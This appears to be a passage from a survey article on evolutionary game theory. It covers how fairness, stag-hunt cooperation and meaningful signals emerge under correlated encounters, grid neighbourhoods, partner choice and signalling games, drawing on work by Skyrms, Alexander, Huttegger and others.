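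Equal division took over in 9,972 of 10,000 runs. To find out why, Alexander and Skyrms compared the grid with the populations from the previous section in which each member got eight random partners every generation. They tried both copying rules in each setting. The table shows how many runs out of 10,000 ended in equal division.

| | Copy the most successful | Copy anyone more successful |
|---|---|---|
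| Same neighbours every generation | 9,972 | 9,973 |
| New partners every generation | 6,833 | 6,964 |

Keeping the same neighbours affected the results far more than the choice of copying rule, which made little difference. Fixed neighbours also made the process faster. Populations on the grid took about 16 generations on average to reach equal division, whereas populations under the replicator dynamics with random encounters took about 46 to settle. Grid populations failed to reach equal division only when fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players demanded half at the start.

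Fairness spreads at the edge of a patch of fair players. When a straight border separates fair players from a mixture of players who demand four dimes and players who demand six, a fair player one row behind the border has eight fair neighbours and earns 8 × 5 = 40 dimes. Fair players on the border can see this, so they will change their demand only if someone across the border earns more than 40.

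A player on the other side who demands six gets nothing from its three fair neighbours, so it earns at most 5 × 6 = 30, when its other five neighbours all demand four. A player who demands four earns at most 32. The fair player directly opposite can earn 35, because seven of its eight neighbours make compatible demands. The players across the border therefore copy their fair neighbours, and the patch grows.

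More extreme demands can spread for a while. Someone who demands nine dimes and has five neighbours demanding one earns 45, more than anyone nearby, so all the neighbours copy the demand for nine. These players are then surrounded by others who demand nine, and they get nothing from one another. In the next round, the fair demand regains more players than it lost.

Alexander and Skyrms found much the same behaviour when each player has four neighbours. A lone border player who demands six can earn 18, while the fair player opposite earns 15, so the greedy player keeps its demand at first. But the players beside it, who demand four, copy their fair neighbours, who earn 20. The player behind it copies the demand for six. In the next round, the greedy player has three fair neighbours and one greedy one, so it earns nothing.

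Fairness can spread through a grid that starts without it. When Alexander and Skyrms excluded demands of five, only demands of four and six survived, and the population alternated between two patterns. They then let players occasionally try a demand at random. As soon as a very small clump of fair players appeared, it grew until it covered the grid. Equal division is not inevitable, though, because a few fair players can be arranged so that each one's most successful neighbour demands six.

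Correlation develops on the grid because people copy those they bargain with, so neighbours become alike. If partners change every generation, copying still spreads successful demands, but fair players do not stay together. *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (Alexander 2007) extends this approach to other norms and networks. For cooperation, it covers grids, small-world networks (where a few long-distance links join otherwise local groups), networks that limit how many connections people have, and networks whose connections change. Alexander argues that much moral behaviour exists because it benefits each person as much as possible, given how society is structured.

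*Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2026) argues that in some social dilemmas, more correlation can stabilise inefficient outcomes that were unattainable with less. This problem does not arise when everyone asks for less than half the cake, because newcomers who ask for half can enter such a population at any level of correlation.

### When greedy players avoid one another

Players on the grid can't choose whom to bargain with. Skyrms's formula doesn't allow for choice either, since it makes greedy players meet each other more often than they would by chance. D'Arms and colleagues object that greedy players would try to avoid each other. Two greedy players get nothing when they meet, so they have as much reason to stay apart as fair players have to find one another. Modest players get the same share whoever they meet, so they have no reason to seek out or avoid anyone.

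Skyrms suggested that like tends to meet like because populations do not disperse much. D'Arms and colleagues reply that this might justify correlation between genetic relatives, but Skyrms gives no reason to think that people inherit their demands for cake. He also wants the explanation to cover culture. They accept that correlation is plausible if children learn norms from their parents and later deal with people who grew up with them. But people who choose demands by expected payoff need not imitate those around them. In a mostly modest population, for instance, such people would demand two-thirds.

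D'Arms and colleagues therefore gave each strategy its own correlation. They used Skyrms's formula for positive correlations and p(S) + e·p(S) for negative ones, so a correlation of −0.2 makes players a fifth less likely to meet their own kind than under random pairing. The polymorphism returned in a set of runs where fair players had a correlation of 0.2 and modest and greedy players had none. Its basin of attraction was about 67% larger when greedy players instead had a correlation of −0.2.

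The formulas show why. For a population of only modest and greedy players, the table gives the mix in which both types earn the same, and what a few fair newcomers would then earn. The calculation assumes a very large population, so it only approximates the simulations.

| Correlations (modest, fair, greedy) | Modest–greedy mix | Payoff to fair newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.25 |
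| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 5/8 and 3/8 | 0.35 |
| (0, 0.2, 0) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.30 |
| (0, 0.2, −0.2) | 3/8 and 5/8 | 0.25 |

Modest and greedy players earn 1/3 in all four cases, so fair newcomers must earn more than that to spread. If only fair players tend to meet their own kind, newcomers earn 1/4 + e/4, and e has to exceed 1/3. If greedy players also tend to meet their own kind, e only has to exceed 1/6. If greedy players avoid each other instead, the same number of modest players can support more of them. Fair newcomers then meet more people who leave them with nothing, which cancels out the benefit of seeking each other.

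### The cost of being choosy

Looking for a suitable partner takes time, and someone who turns down too many people may end up with nobody. Modest players avoid this problem because they accept any partner. D'Arms and colleagues added a penalty that rises with how selective players are and how hard it is to find the partners they want. The penalty is c·e·(1 − p) for fair players and c·|e|·p for greedy players, where p is the type's own share of the population, e is its correlation, and c scales the penalty. With c = 0.3 and correlations of 0 for modest players, 0.2 for fair players and −0.2 for greedy players, the basin of the polymorphism grew by roughly another 13%.

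This penalty is largest for fair players when they are rare. A fair newcomer loses almost 0.06, while greedy players who make up half the population lose 0.03 and modest players lose nothing. D'Arms and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the value of c arbitrarily, and they found that higher values made the polymorphism's basin even larger.

Even so, the formula may understate how hard it is to find rare partners. Schamehorn points out that a fair player loses 0.03 when half the population is fair and only twice as much when one person in a million is. In the second case, a fair player would need about 693,000 random meetings to have an even chance of finding another. Schamehorn instead subtracted from players' payoffs for each attempt to find a partner. This also let greedy players search the longest, because they had the most to gain from a successful match.

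With this charge, the polymorphism's basin was slightly smaller than without search costs. The charge made it harder for modest players to find partners too, and greedy players depend on modest ones. The effect of search costs on fairness therefore depends on which players bear them, and the 13% increase is not a general result.

### Can greedy players become too good at finding partners?

Skyrms accepts that changing who meets whom can change the outcome, as it can in almost any game, but argues that his model can withstand small changes. At e = 0.2, the model is structurally stable, meaning that a sufficiently small change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of movement the same. For example, if fair players keep a correlation of 0.2, they can still invade as long as the greedy players' correlation is above 1/7, or about 0.14. D'Arms and colleagues made a much larger change, reducing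 the greedy players' correlation to zero and then to −0.2.

Skyrms also suspected that if players were better at finding and avoiding their own kind, the polymorphism would become unstable again. Schamehorn describes a related reply by Skyrms, in which greedy players come to outnumber the modest partners available. Suppose every modest player has a greedy partner. If the two groups were the same size, greedy players would earn 2/3 and modest players 1/3, so the proportion of greedy players would grow until they outnumbered modest players two to one. Half of the greedy players would then have modest partners, while the other half would meet each other and get nothing.

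This gives fair players a chance to invade. In a population that is one-third modest and two-thirds greedy, fair newcomers with a correlation of e earn 1/2 × (e + (1 − e)/3) = 1/6 + e/3, so they can invade once e exceeds 1/2. D'Arms and colleagues report that making greedy players avoid each other more only helped the polymorphism, even when they increased the correlation between fair players to match. That cannot hold at every level of correlation, because fair players who always meet each other earn half the cake, while members of the polymorphism earn only a third each.

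Barrett and colleagues propose another way of choosing partners, in which greedy players look for modest ones and fair players only avoid greedy ones. A greedy player gets nothing from a fair or greedy partner, so it would do better to look for modest players than just to avoid other greedy ones. They expected this arrangement to enlarge the polymorphism's basin, as avoidance had in the simulations by D'Arms and colleagues. But when Schamehorn simulated it without search costs, the basin shrank as the strength of these preferences rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. Overshooting may explain this, since the population wasted more cake as greedy players became more numerous.

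Search costs complicate this result too. When Schamehorn added costs similar to those of D'Arms and colleagues, the polymorphism's basin effectively disappeared at a strength of 0.75. When each attempt to find a partner instead used up some of a player's resources, the basin survived even at 0.95. When fair players were rare, they often ran out of resources before they found an acceptable partner, while greedy players could usually find a modest one.

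### How strong would partner preferences become?

All these models fix the strength of players' preferences in advance. Schamehorn also gave each fair and greedy player its own preference, drawn at random between complete avoidance and complete attraction. With the kind of partner choice that D'Arms and colleagues had used, the polymorphism almost disappeared. Many greedy players started with little tendency to avoid each other, and their numbers fell before they could benefit from avoidance.

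In one run, the population began with 88% modest, 4% fair and 8% greedy players. By the nineteenth generation, greedy players made up more than half the population, and only 2.4% were fair. But the remaining fair players tended strongly to meet each other. Their average correlation passed 0.62, and about 60 generations later they had driven the greedy players to extinction.

When preferences took the form suggested by Barrett and colleagues, the polymorphism won more often, but the results varied widely from run to run. Almost every starting mix that usually led to the polymorphism produced equal shares at least once. In one case, the successors of a single fair player who strongly tended to avoid greedy partners took over the whole population.

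These runs are weak evidence about which preferences would evolve. A strategy's success determined how many of its users continued into the next generation, but the simulation chose which ones at random, so a fair player who found good partners was no more likely to pass on its preference than one who didn't. The results also depend on the initial preferences, which were as likely to harm a player as to help it.

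Whether the equal split survives therefore depends on how easily greedy people can avoid one another, as well as on how easily fair people can find each other. By Skyrms's formula, if greedy players have a correlation above 1/4, fair newcomers can invade even when their own encounters are random. If greedy players meet at random, fair players need a correlation above 1/3 to invade. A village where people cannot avoid their neighbours is closer to the grid, while a large market where traders can inspect each other's past demands and walk away is closer to the models with partner choice. Skyrms concedes that a complete explanation needs independent evidence that people met their own kind often enough while the norm was developing.

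## How does cooperation get started in a stag hunt?

Players in divide-the-cake bargain over a cake that already exists. More often, people have to produce something together before they can share it, and anyone who makes the effort risks being let down. In Rousseau's stag hunt, for example, a hunter who waits for the stag gets nothing if the other leaves to catch a hare.

Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, argues that this game models the social contract better than the Prisoner's Dilemma, which philosophers have discussed far more. A social contract has to be an equilibrium, or people would abandon it. The state of nature has to be one too, or people would have no trouble leaving it. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, mutual defection. The stag hunt has one where everyone hunts hare, which represents the state of nature, and another where everyone hunts stag, which represents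 the social contract. The game also models reform, with hunting hare as living with existing arrangements and hunting stag as working for better ones without knowing whether others will help.

Skyrms uses Hume's rowers to show how easily one game turns into another. If two men sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone only turns the boat in circles, so they are in a stag hunt. If each has a pair of oars and a hot dinner is waiting across the lake, each will row, whatever the other does. If there is no dinner and both are exhausted, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would rather not row, whatever the other does, although both would like to get home.

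### How repetition turns one game into the other

Many apparent Prisoner's Dilemmas are single episodes in a longer relationship. Hobbes and Hume both thought that people keep their word partly because of how others will treat them later. Skyrms formalizes this argument by repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. After each round there is a 60% chance of another, so a pair plays 2.5 rounds on average. Trigger players cooperate until their partner defects, and always defect afterward. Everyone else defects in every round.

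| | Against Trigger | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 7.5 | 4 |
| Always Defect | 7 | 5 |

Two Trigger players earn 3 in each of the 2.5 rounds, for a total of 7.5. A defector who meets a Trigger player earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the remaining 1.5, for a total of 7. Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, so the repeated game is a stag hunt.

Trigger players do better than defectors only if they make up more than two-thirds of the population. This threshold falls as relationships get longer. If pairs play *n* rounds on average, it is 1/(*n* − 1), which is one-ninth for ten rounds. If they average two rounds or fewer, Trigger can't spread at all. Repetition can make cooperation much easier to start, but some people still have to cooperate first. Someone who prepares for the worst will always defect, because that guarantees a payoff of 5, while Trigger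 guarantees only 4. Skyrms concludes that repetition changes the problem of cooperation into a different one rather than solving it.

In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) finds the same pattern in a biological model by Maynard Smith. Pairs of mice settle in haystacks and play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which payoffs are numbers of offspring. Two cooperators have two offspring each, and two defectors have one each. A defector paired with a cooperator has three, and the cooperator has none. Their descendants keep playing until the farmer tears down the haystacks and the mice scatter.

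If haystacks last two generations, a cooperative founder leaves four descendants when paired with another cooperator and none when paired with a defector. A defecting founder leaves three when paired with a cooperator and one when paired with another defector. So the founders are playing a stag hunt, in which cooperation spreads only if more than half of them cooperate. If the haystacks last three generations, the threshold drops to one-sixth. As in the repeated game, the model explains how cooperation can last once it is common, but not how it began.

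### Why three-quarters must already hunt stag

Suppose that two hunters who cooperate get 4 each, a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. The equilibrium where both hunt stag is payoff-dominant, because it gives each hunter more than the equilibrium where both hunt hare. The hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. In a two-player game like this one, that means hunting hare is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to do either, since it gives an expected payoff of 3 and hunting stag gives only 2. If a hare were worth 1 instead, the stag equilibrium would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

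In a large population with random encounters, a stag hunter earns 4*s* on average, where *s* is the fraction of the population that hunts stag. This exceeds the 3 that a hare hunter earns only when *s* is above 3/4. Under the discrete replicator rule, a population that starts with 70% stag hunters has 55% after five generations and fewer than 1% after ten. One that starts with 80% has 86% after five and 94% after ten. The threshold is the value of a hare divided by the value of a share in the stag. If a hare were worth 3.5, more than seven-eighths of the population would already have to hunt stag for stag hunting to spread.

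Cooperation is harder to start in larger hunting parties. Hume thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand could not. If everyone in a party has to cooperate and the payoffs don't change with party size, stag hunting spreads among parties of three only when more than 87% of the population already hunts stag. For parties of a thousand, the figure is 99.97%.

A population of hare hunters can't cross these thresholds under the replicator dynamics. If individuals rarely experiment with the other strategy, a finite population will eventually switch to hunting stag, but with these payoffs it switches back to hare much more easily. Signals exchanged before the hunt can also help cooperation get started by letting stag hunters recognise one another.

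Skyrms reports that in a series of laboratory experiments, hunting stag was the most common choice in the first round. When subjects kept playing with random partners, their group usually ended up at the equilibrium whose basin of attraction contained its starting mix of choices. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio changed the payoffs and the names of the actions from game to game, and their subjects still converged on the payoff-dominant choice. But people come to a laboratory with a lifetime's experience of cooperation, so these experiments are weak evidence about how cooperation first began.

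Being more likely to meet their own kind can help stag hunters, as it helped fair players, but the correlation has to be much stronger. By Skyrms's formula, a few stag hunters in a population of hare hunters meet one another with probability *e* and earn 4*e*, so *e* has to exceed 3/4 for them to do better than hare hunters. For fair players in divide-the-cake, *e* had to exceed only 1/6.

### Hunting with neighbours

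Playing with fixed neighbours can create strong correlation, but whether stag hunting survives also depends on how people learn. In one example, hunters are arranged in a circle and each plays with the person on either side. A long run of stag hunters is next to a long run of hare hunters. The stag hunter where the two runs meet has one neighbour of each kind and earns 4.

Suppose first that people use best reply, meaning they assume their neighbours will do the same as last time and choose whatever would earn the most. The stag hunter at the border with the hare hunters would have earned 6 by hunting hare, so that hunter switches. The next stag hunter is then at the border and switches too, and so on around the circle.

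If people copy their most successful neighbour, both groups survive. The stag hunter at the border sees a hare hunter who earned 6 and a stag hunter who earned 8, so he keeps hunting stag. The hare hunter across the border sees only a stag hunter who earned 4 and a hare hunter who earned 6, so he keeps hunting hare.

Glenn Ellison (1993) studied best reply on a circle with a small chance of error. The population spent most of its time hunting hare, as it did with random encounters, but it reached that state much faster. Skyrms concludes that a social contract in a small, local group could collapse very quickly. Zollman's *Talking to Neighbors* cites a similar result from Lee and Valentinyi for best reply on a grid where each person has four neighbours. As the grid grows without limit, hare hunting becomes certain to take over, even if nobody ever makes a mistake.

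Cooperation can be more likely when one person is at the centre of a network. Skyrms adapts an example from Jackson and Watts in which everyone hunts only with a central Huntsman, who reconsiders much less often than the others. The players use best reply, so if the Huntsman happens to try stag, everyone will probably be hunting stag within two rounds, and a switch to hare spreads just as fast. In the long run, the group spends about half its time hunting stag.

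Imitation produces more cooperation. Skyrms put stag hunters and hare hunters on the kind of grid he and Alexander had used for bargaining, where each player has eight neighbours, and had them copy their most successful neighbour. According to Zollman, stag hunting took over in 99% of the starting populations Skyrms sampled.

Cooperation is much harder to start on a grid full of hare hunters. With payoffs of 4, 0 and 3, a hare hunter earns 8 × 3 = 24 from eight neighbours. A stag hunter needs seven stag-hunting neighbours to earn more, so at least eight people have to switch together before anyone has a reason to copy them. Even then, the group grows only to a block of nine. The best-placed stag hunters on the edge of the block have five stag-hunting neighbours and earn only 20, so the hare hunters facing them keep hunting hare. Zollman shows that a block of nine can spread only if a hare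 is worth less than five-eighths of a share in the stag.

Separate blocks can still merge. Where two blocks form an inside corner, the stag hunter at the corner has seven stag-hunting neighbours and earns 28, so the hare hunter in the gap copies that hunter. This may be one reason stag hunting does so well when a population starts with many scattered stag hunters.

The obstacle disappears if people can see beyond those they hunt with. If each person can watch the nearest 24 people instead of the nearest eight, a hare hunter beside a large block of stag hunters can see those in the block's second row, who hunt only with other stag hunters and earn 32. The hare hunter copies them, and the block grows. This works for any payoffs that make the game a stag hunt. Skyrms therefore considers it crucial that people observe more neighbours than they interact with.

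Looking only at one's own partner hinders cooperation instead. A hare hunter never earns less than their partner in the same hunt, so someone who copies only more successful partners will never switch from hare to stag. Theorems show that, under certain conditions, imitators on a network who make occasional mistakes will reach the efficient equilibrium, but *Imitation, network size, and efficiency* points out that the theorems guarantee full convergence only in the long run.

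### Choosing whom to hunt with

People can also leave partners who let them down. Skyrms and Pemantle's *Learning to Network* (2004) develops a model from their earlier paper, *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* (2000). In the model, a small group of people learn whom to visit. At first, each person always hunts stag or always hunts hare.

1. Each person keeps a weight for everyone else in the group. All the weights start at 1.
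2. Every day, each person chooses someone to visit, with a probability proportional to that person's weight. Hosts accept every visitor, and there is always time for all the visits.
3. The visitor and host hunt together. Two stag hunters get 1 each, a stag hunter with a hare hunter gets 0, and a hare hunter always gets 0.75. These are the earlier payoffs divided by four.
4. At the end of the day, both people add what they got to their weight for the other.

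In a group of ten, a stag hunter's chance of visiting any particular person starts at 1/9, or 11%. One successful hunt with another stag hunter doubles that person's weight, which raises the chance of visiting them again to 2/10, or 20%. A failed hunt with a hare hunter adds nothing. As successes accumulate, stag hunters visit one another more often.

Hare hunters also end up together, though they earn the same with anyone. Once stag hunters stop visiting them, their only visitors are other hare hunters, and each visit adds to the weight the host gives the visitor. Skyrms and Pemantle proved that in the limit each type visits only its own kind, and their simulations approached this state quickly. If half of a large population hunts stag and encounters are random, stag hunters average 0.5 and hare hunters 0.75. After the two types separate, stag hunters get 1 and hare hunters still get 0.75.

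Skyrms and Pemantle then let people switch between hunting stag and hunting hare. Each person occasionally compares how the two strategies are doing across the whole group and switches if the other one is doing better. The table shows how often the group ended up all hunting stag or all hunting hare.

| Chance of reconsidering | All stag | All hare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 78% |
| 1% | 71% | 29% |

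Cooperation does best when people change partners quickly but change strategies slowly. Stag hunters then have time to find one another and do well, and the hare hunters copy them. If people reconsider their strategies often, most do so while encounters are still nearly random and hare hunters are doing better, so they switch to hare or stay with it.

The same pattern appears when people learn both whom to visit and what to hunt from their own payoffs instead of by imitation. In this version, a group of ten starts with two committed stag hunters, two committed hare hunters and six people with no preference. Skyrms and Pemantle varied how quickly people settled on partners by changing the initial weight each person gave to visiting each of the other nine. If all nine weights start at 0.01, one payoff of 1 raises the chance of visiting that partner again from 11% to 93%, but if they start at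 10, it raises the chance only to 12%. Small initial weights favoured stag hunting and large ones favoured hare hunting.

Best reply leads to a different society if people quickly learn whom to visit. Stag hunters then keep meeting stag hunters, and hare hunters keep meeting hare hunters, so each person's best reply to their last partner is to keep the same strategy. The group remains split into two classes that never deal with each other.

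Forgetting also affects who meets whom. *Network formation by reinforcement learning* (Pemantle and Skyrms, 2004) shows that if people give even slightly less weight to older payoffs, the group eventually breaks up into small cliques. When the discount is slight, this can take so long that nobody would ever observe it.

Stag hunters find one another much sooner, even when a hunt takes three people. Skyrms and Pemantle ran simulations with six stag hunters and six hare hunters who halved their old weights each round. Within 50 rounds, a stag hunter's chance of visiting a hare hunter had fallen below half a percent in all 1,000 runs. Hare hunters sometimes formed habits too early, and in 384 runs at least one was still hunting with a stag hunter after 10,000 rounds. When people kept 80% of their old weights instead of half, this happened in only six runs.

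Experiments with people also suggest that choosing partners helps. *Free neighborhood choice boosts socially optimal outcomes in stag-hunt coordination problem* reports that groups with fixed neighbours have mostly converged on the inefficient outcome, but that letting people choose their neighbours led to more efficient outcomes.

Two of the model's assumptions help stag hunters. First, unwelcome visitors don't hurt them, because the day is long enough for every hunt. If each visit used up time, hare hunters could do them more harm. Second, the model starts with several people who already hunt stag or might try it, whereas a single stag hunter would have no partner to find. Skyrms points out that once everyone hunts stag, nobody can gain by switching to hare, so cooperation remains stable even if partner choice ends and encounters become random again. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a return to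 random encounters would let defectors take over.

### Hunting first and dividing afterwards

All these models assume that successful hunters share the stag equally. *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation* (Wagner 2012) drops this assumption by combining the stag hunt with the demand game. Players first choose whether to hunt stag or hare. If both choose stag, each makes a modest, fair or greedy demand for a share of it. The table shows the payoffs when a whole stag is worth 4 and a hare is worth *H*.

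| | Against modest | Against fair | Against greedy | Against hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, modest | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Stag, fair | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag, greedy | 2.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hare | *H* | *H* | *H* | *H* |

When this demand game was played alone, 71.7% of Wagner's random starting points led to equal division. In the combined game, more than 71.7% of the populations that ended up hunting stag divided equally, whatever the value of a hare. Unequal division never survived when a hare was worth more than 1.33, because modest players could do better by leaving to hunt hare, and greedy players then had nobody to exploit. At lower values, unequal division remained stable but became rarer.

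The payoffs explain why unequal division became rarer. Every stag hunter gets nothing from a hare hunter, whatever they would have demanded, so under the continuous replicator dynamics hare hunters slow the competition between demands but don't change its course. However, stag hunters earn only 1.33 each in the modest–greedy polymorphism, compared with 2 in a fair population. Populations heading for unequal shares are therefore more likely to stop hunting stag. The option of hunting hare doesn't make any of them fair, but it raises the proportion of fair populations among those that still hunt stag.

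Wagner also found that when a hare was worth little compared with the stag, more starting points led to cooperation in the combined game than in an ordinary stag hunt where each hunter gets 2. This is surprising because bargaining can waste part of the stag but can't make it bigger. Two stag hunters share at most 4, so on average they can't do better than in the ordinary game. Cooperation is therefore no more likely in the combined game for any given starting share of stag hunters.

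The difference comes from how the starting mixes are drawn. With one stag strategy and one hare strategy, 25% of random mixes contain a quarter or fewer stag hunters, but with three stag strategies and one hare strategy, fewer than 2% do. To check whether the result was a side effect of including only one hare strategy, Wagner tested a version with three of each, giving hare hunters one strategy for each demand they would have made after catching a stag. Cooperation still had a larger basin than in the ordinary game, though for a narrower range of payoffs. But even with these six strategies, only about 10% of random mixes contain a quarter or fewer stag hunters, so the comparison still favours cooperation when a hare is worth little. The finding about equal division doesn't have this problem, because adding hare strategies doesn't change how the mix of demands among stag hunters is drawn.

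## How do signals acquire meaning, and does talk change the outcome?

If hunters could announce their plans, they might start a stag hunt without waiting for three-quarters of the population to join. But an announcement works only if its signals already mean something, and people could not have agreed on what the first signals meant without already having a language. Rousseau noticed this circularity, and the philosopher W. V. Quine used it to cast doubt on the idea that meaning rests on convention. Lewis wrote *Convention* in reply to Quine.

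Lewis thought people might settle on a signal because it stands out. For example, someone who finds quicksand could warn others by planting a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, objects that travellers would already have to see the scarecrow as a stand-in for themselves, which is part of what needs explaining. Lewis also assumed that people keep to a convention because they have common knowledge of the situation, meaning that everyone knows the facts, knows that the others know them, and so on. But people may need to communicate to gain this knowledge.

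Peter Godfrey-Smith notes in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that the players in Lewis's signalling games already have thoughts about the world, whereas Skyrms showed that similar signalling can evolve among much simpler creatures.

### A lookout and a hunter

Lewis's simplest game has two states of the world, two signals and two acts. Suppose a herd is equally likely to go east or west. A lookout sees which way it went and raises a red or green flag. A hunter sees only the flag and then goes east or west. Both get 1 if the hunter goes the same way as the herd, and 0 otherwise. The table shows each player's average payoff.

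| | Hunter: red east, green west | Hunter: green east, red west | Hunter: always east | Hunter: always west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookout: red for east, green for west | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lookout: green for east, red for west | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lookout: always red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lookout: always green | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two combinations with a payoff of 1 are signalling systems. Red means east in one and west in the other. The game also has pooling equilibria, in which the lookout ignores the herd, the hunter ignores the flag, and the signals carry no information. Only the signalling systems are evolutionarily stable, but they are equally good, so the players cannot choose between them by reasoning alone.

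Under replicator dynamics, one of the two equally good systems takes over. Suppose that 60% of lookouts use red for east, 45% of hunters read red as east, and everyone else uses the opposite system. Lookouts who use red for east succeed 45% of the time and the others 55%, while hunters who read red as east succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. Under the discrete rule, 55% of each population uses "red means east" after one generation, and 96% does after five. If only 35% of hunters had initially read red as east, the opposite system would have won. The meaning of red is therefore a convention determined by the starting mix.

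This example leaves out lookouts and hunters who ignore the herd or the flag, but adding them doesn't prevent signalling from evolving. In a pooling population, everyone succeeds half the time. A few lookouts and hunters who share a signalling system also succeed half the time with the rest of the population, but always succeed with each other, so they spread. Average payoffs rise along every path, which rules out endless cycles. Huttegger proves that almost every starting mix leads to a signalling system.

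Individual learners can also reach a signalling system. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) describes a learning process in which the lookout has an urn for each direction and the hunter has one for each flag. Each draws a ball to decide what to do, and after a success each adds a ball of the same colour to the urn they used. With two equally likely states, such learners reach a signalling system with probability one. People can be much faster. Zollman cites an experiment in which Blume and colleagues gave small groups signals with no prior meaning, and the groups settled on a system in fewer than 20 plays.

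A population can also have more than one language. Zollman put 10,000 players on a grid, where each signalled to its eight neighbours and copied a neighbour who had done better. All 10,000 randomly chosen starting points led to populations that used only signalling systems, but the two systems almost always survived in different regions. A listener in such a population learns little about the world from a random member's signal without knowing where on the grid that member is.

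### When one state is more likely

Skyrms wrote in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was a "moral certainty". He retracts this in a later chapter, *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, writing "I was wrong." One reason is that the proof for two states holds only if the states are equally likely.

Suppose the herd goes east 90% of the time. Hunters who always go east succeed 90% of the time without looking at the flag. Half of the lookouts always raise red, and half always raise green. A few honest lookouts do no better than the rest, because nobody pays attention to them. A few hunters who follow the flags succeed only 50% of the time with the lookouts who never change their flag, because they go west half the time. When both directions were equally likely, hunters who ignored the flags also succeeded only half the time, so those who followed them had nothing to lose.

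Some starting mixes therefore lead to no communication. Huttegger's simulations suggest that when one state is almost certain, these mixes are nearly as common as those that lead to signalling. The loss is then small, because hunters who ignore the flag are rarely wrong. Rare events can still be worth signalling if enough depends on them. If a predator appears 10% of the time and responding correctly to it matters nine times as much as responding correctly to its absence, the two states have equal weight, and signalling evolves as before.

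Occasional experiments also help. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008), in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games*, let senders and receivers sometimes switch to a random strategy. When experiments are rare, the state without communication remains stable only if

receivers' rate ÷ senders' rate < 2(2p − 1)² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

where p is the probability of the likelier state. If both groups experiment equally often, communication fails to evolve from some starting mixes only when p is above about 0.79. At p = 0.9, receivers have to experiment about 1.6 times as often as senders to rule out this failure. Twice as often is enough for any p, because the right-hand side never exceeds 2. Receivers' experiments matter because honest senders gain nothing until somebody listens.

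Correlated encounters can help here as they do in divide-the-cake. Suppose one state occurs 80% of the time, players take both roles equally often, and half of the natives always send one signal while the rest always send the other. The natives earn 0.8. A few players with a signalling system earn 1 with their own kind but only 0.65 on average with the natives, so by Skyrms's formula they can invade once *e* exceeds about 0.43.

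### Three directions, three flags

With three or more states, signalling can fail even when all the states are equally likely. Suppose the herd can also go north and the lookouts also have a blue flag. They raise red for both east and west. When the herd goes north, half of them raise green and half raise blue. The hunters go north on either green or blue, which are synonyms, but on red, half go east and half go west. They always succeed when the herd goes north and succeed half the time otherwise, or two-thirds of the time overall. This is partial pooling, in which signals carry only some of the information about the state.

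The synonyms keep better systems from invading. Suppose newcomers use red for east, green for west and blue for north. Native hunters go north when a new lookout raises green for west, and new hunters go west when a native lookout raises green for north. The newcomers succeed only half the time with natives, so they die out if they are rare. They could invade if all the native lookouts used blue for north and all the native hunters went east on red, because they would then succeed two-thirds of the time with natives, as often as natives do with each other, and always succeed among themselves.

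Huttegger proved that some starting mixes lead to partial pooling in every game of this kind with three or more equally likely states. Pawlowitsch proved this independently, by a different method, in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (2008). Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues simulated the three-state game in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* (2009). About 4.7% of random starting points ended in partial pooling and the rest in signalling systems.

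Failures are more common in small populations. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended at or near a signalling system when the sender and receiver populations were each the size listed.

| Population size | No experiments | 1% experiments | 5% experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 41% | 63% | 80% |

Experimentation makes a population less likely to get stuck, but it also causes mistakes. Populations that had reached a signalling system averaged a payoff of about 0.98 with 1% experimentation and 0.90 with 5%. In the corresponding model for very large populations, every simulation with experimentation ended near a signalling system.

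Partial pooling can break down even without deliberate experiments. Selection favours neither synonym and neither response to red, so chance can eventually eliminate one of each and let a better system invade. But players can do worse when there are more states. Hofbauer and Huttegger describe equilibria in which players succeed only 2/*n* of the time with *n* equally likely states, or one time in five with ten states.

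### Talking before the hunt

Lookouts and hunters always want the same thing, but people in a stag hunt have to decide whether to trust a promise that anyone can make. Robert Aumann argued that such a promise can be worthless. If hare hunters do slightly better when their partner goes after the stag, then everyone wants their partner to hunt stag, whatever they plan to do themselves, so everyone will promise to hunt it. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Charness 1998) tested this conjecture in the laboratory. Players coordinated on the better outcome 16% of the time on average without signals, and between 38% and 86% of the time when one player could send a signal. But the subjects already shared a language, so the experiment doesn't show whether signals without meaning could help.

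Arthur Robson found in 1990 that signals could change the outcome. In the previous section's stag hunt, the payoffs are 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for a lone stag hunter. If everyone hunts hare, a few newcomers can do better by raising a hand before each hunt, then hunting stag with anyone who does the same and hare with everyone else. They earn 3 with the natives, as the natives do, and 4 with each other. They can therefore spread from any starting share, whereas ordinary stag hunters need three-quarters of the population. But they spread slowly, taking roughly 300 generations to grow from 1% to half the population under the discrete replicator rule.

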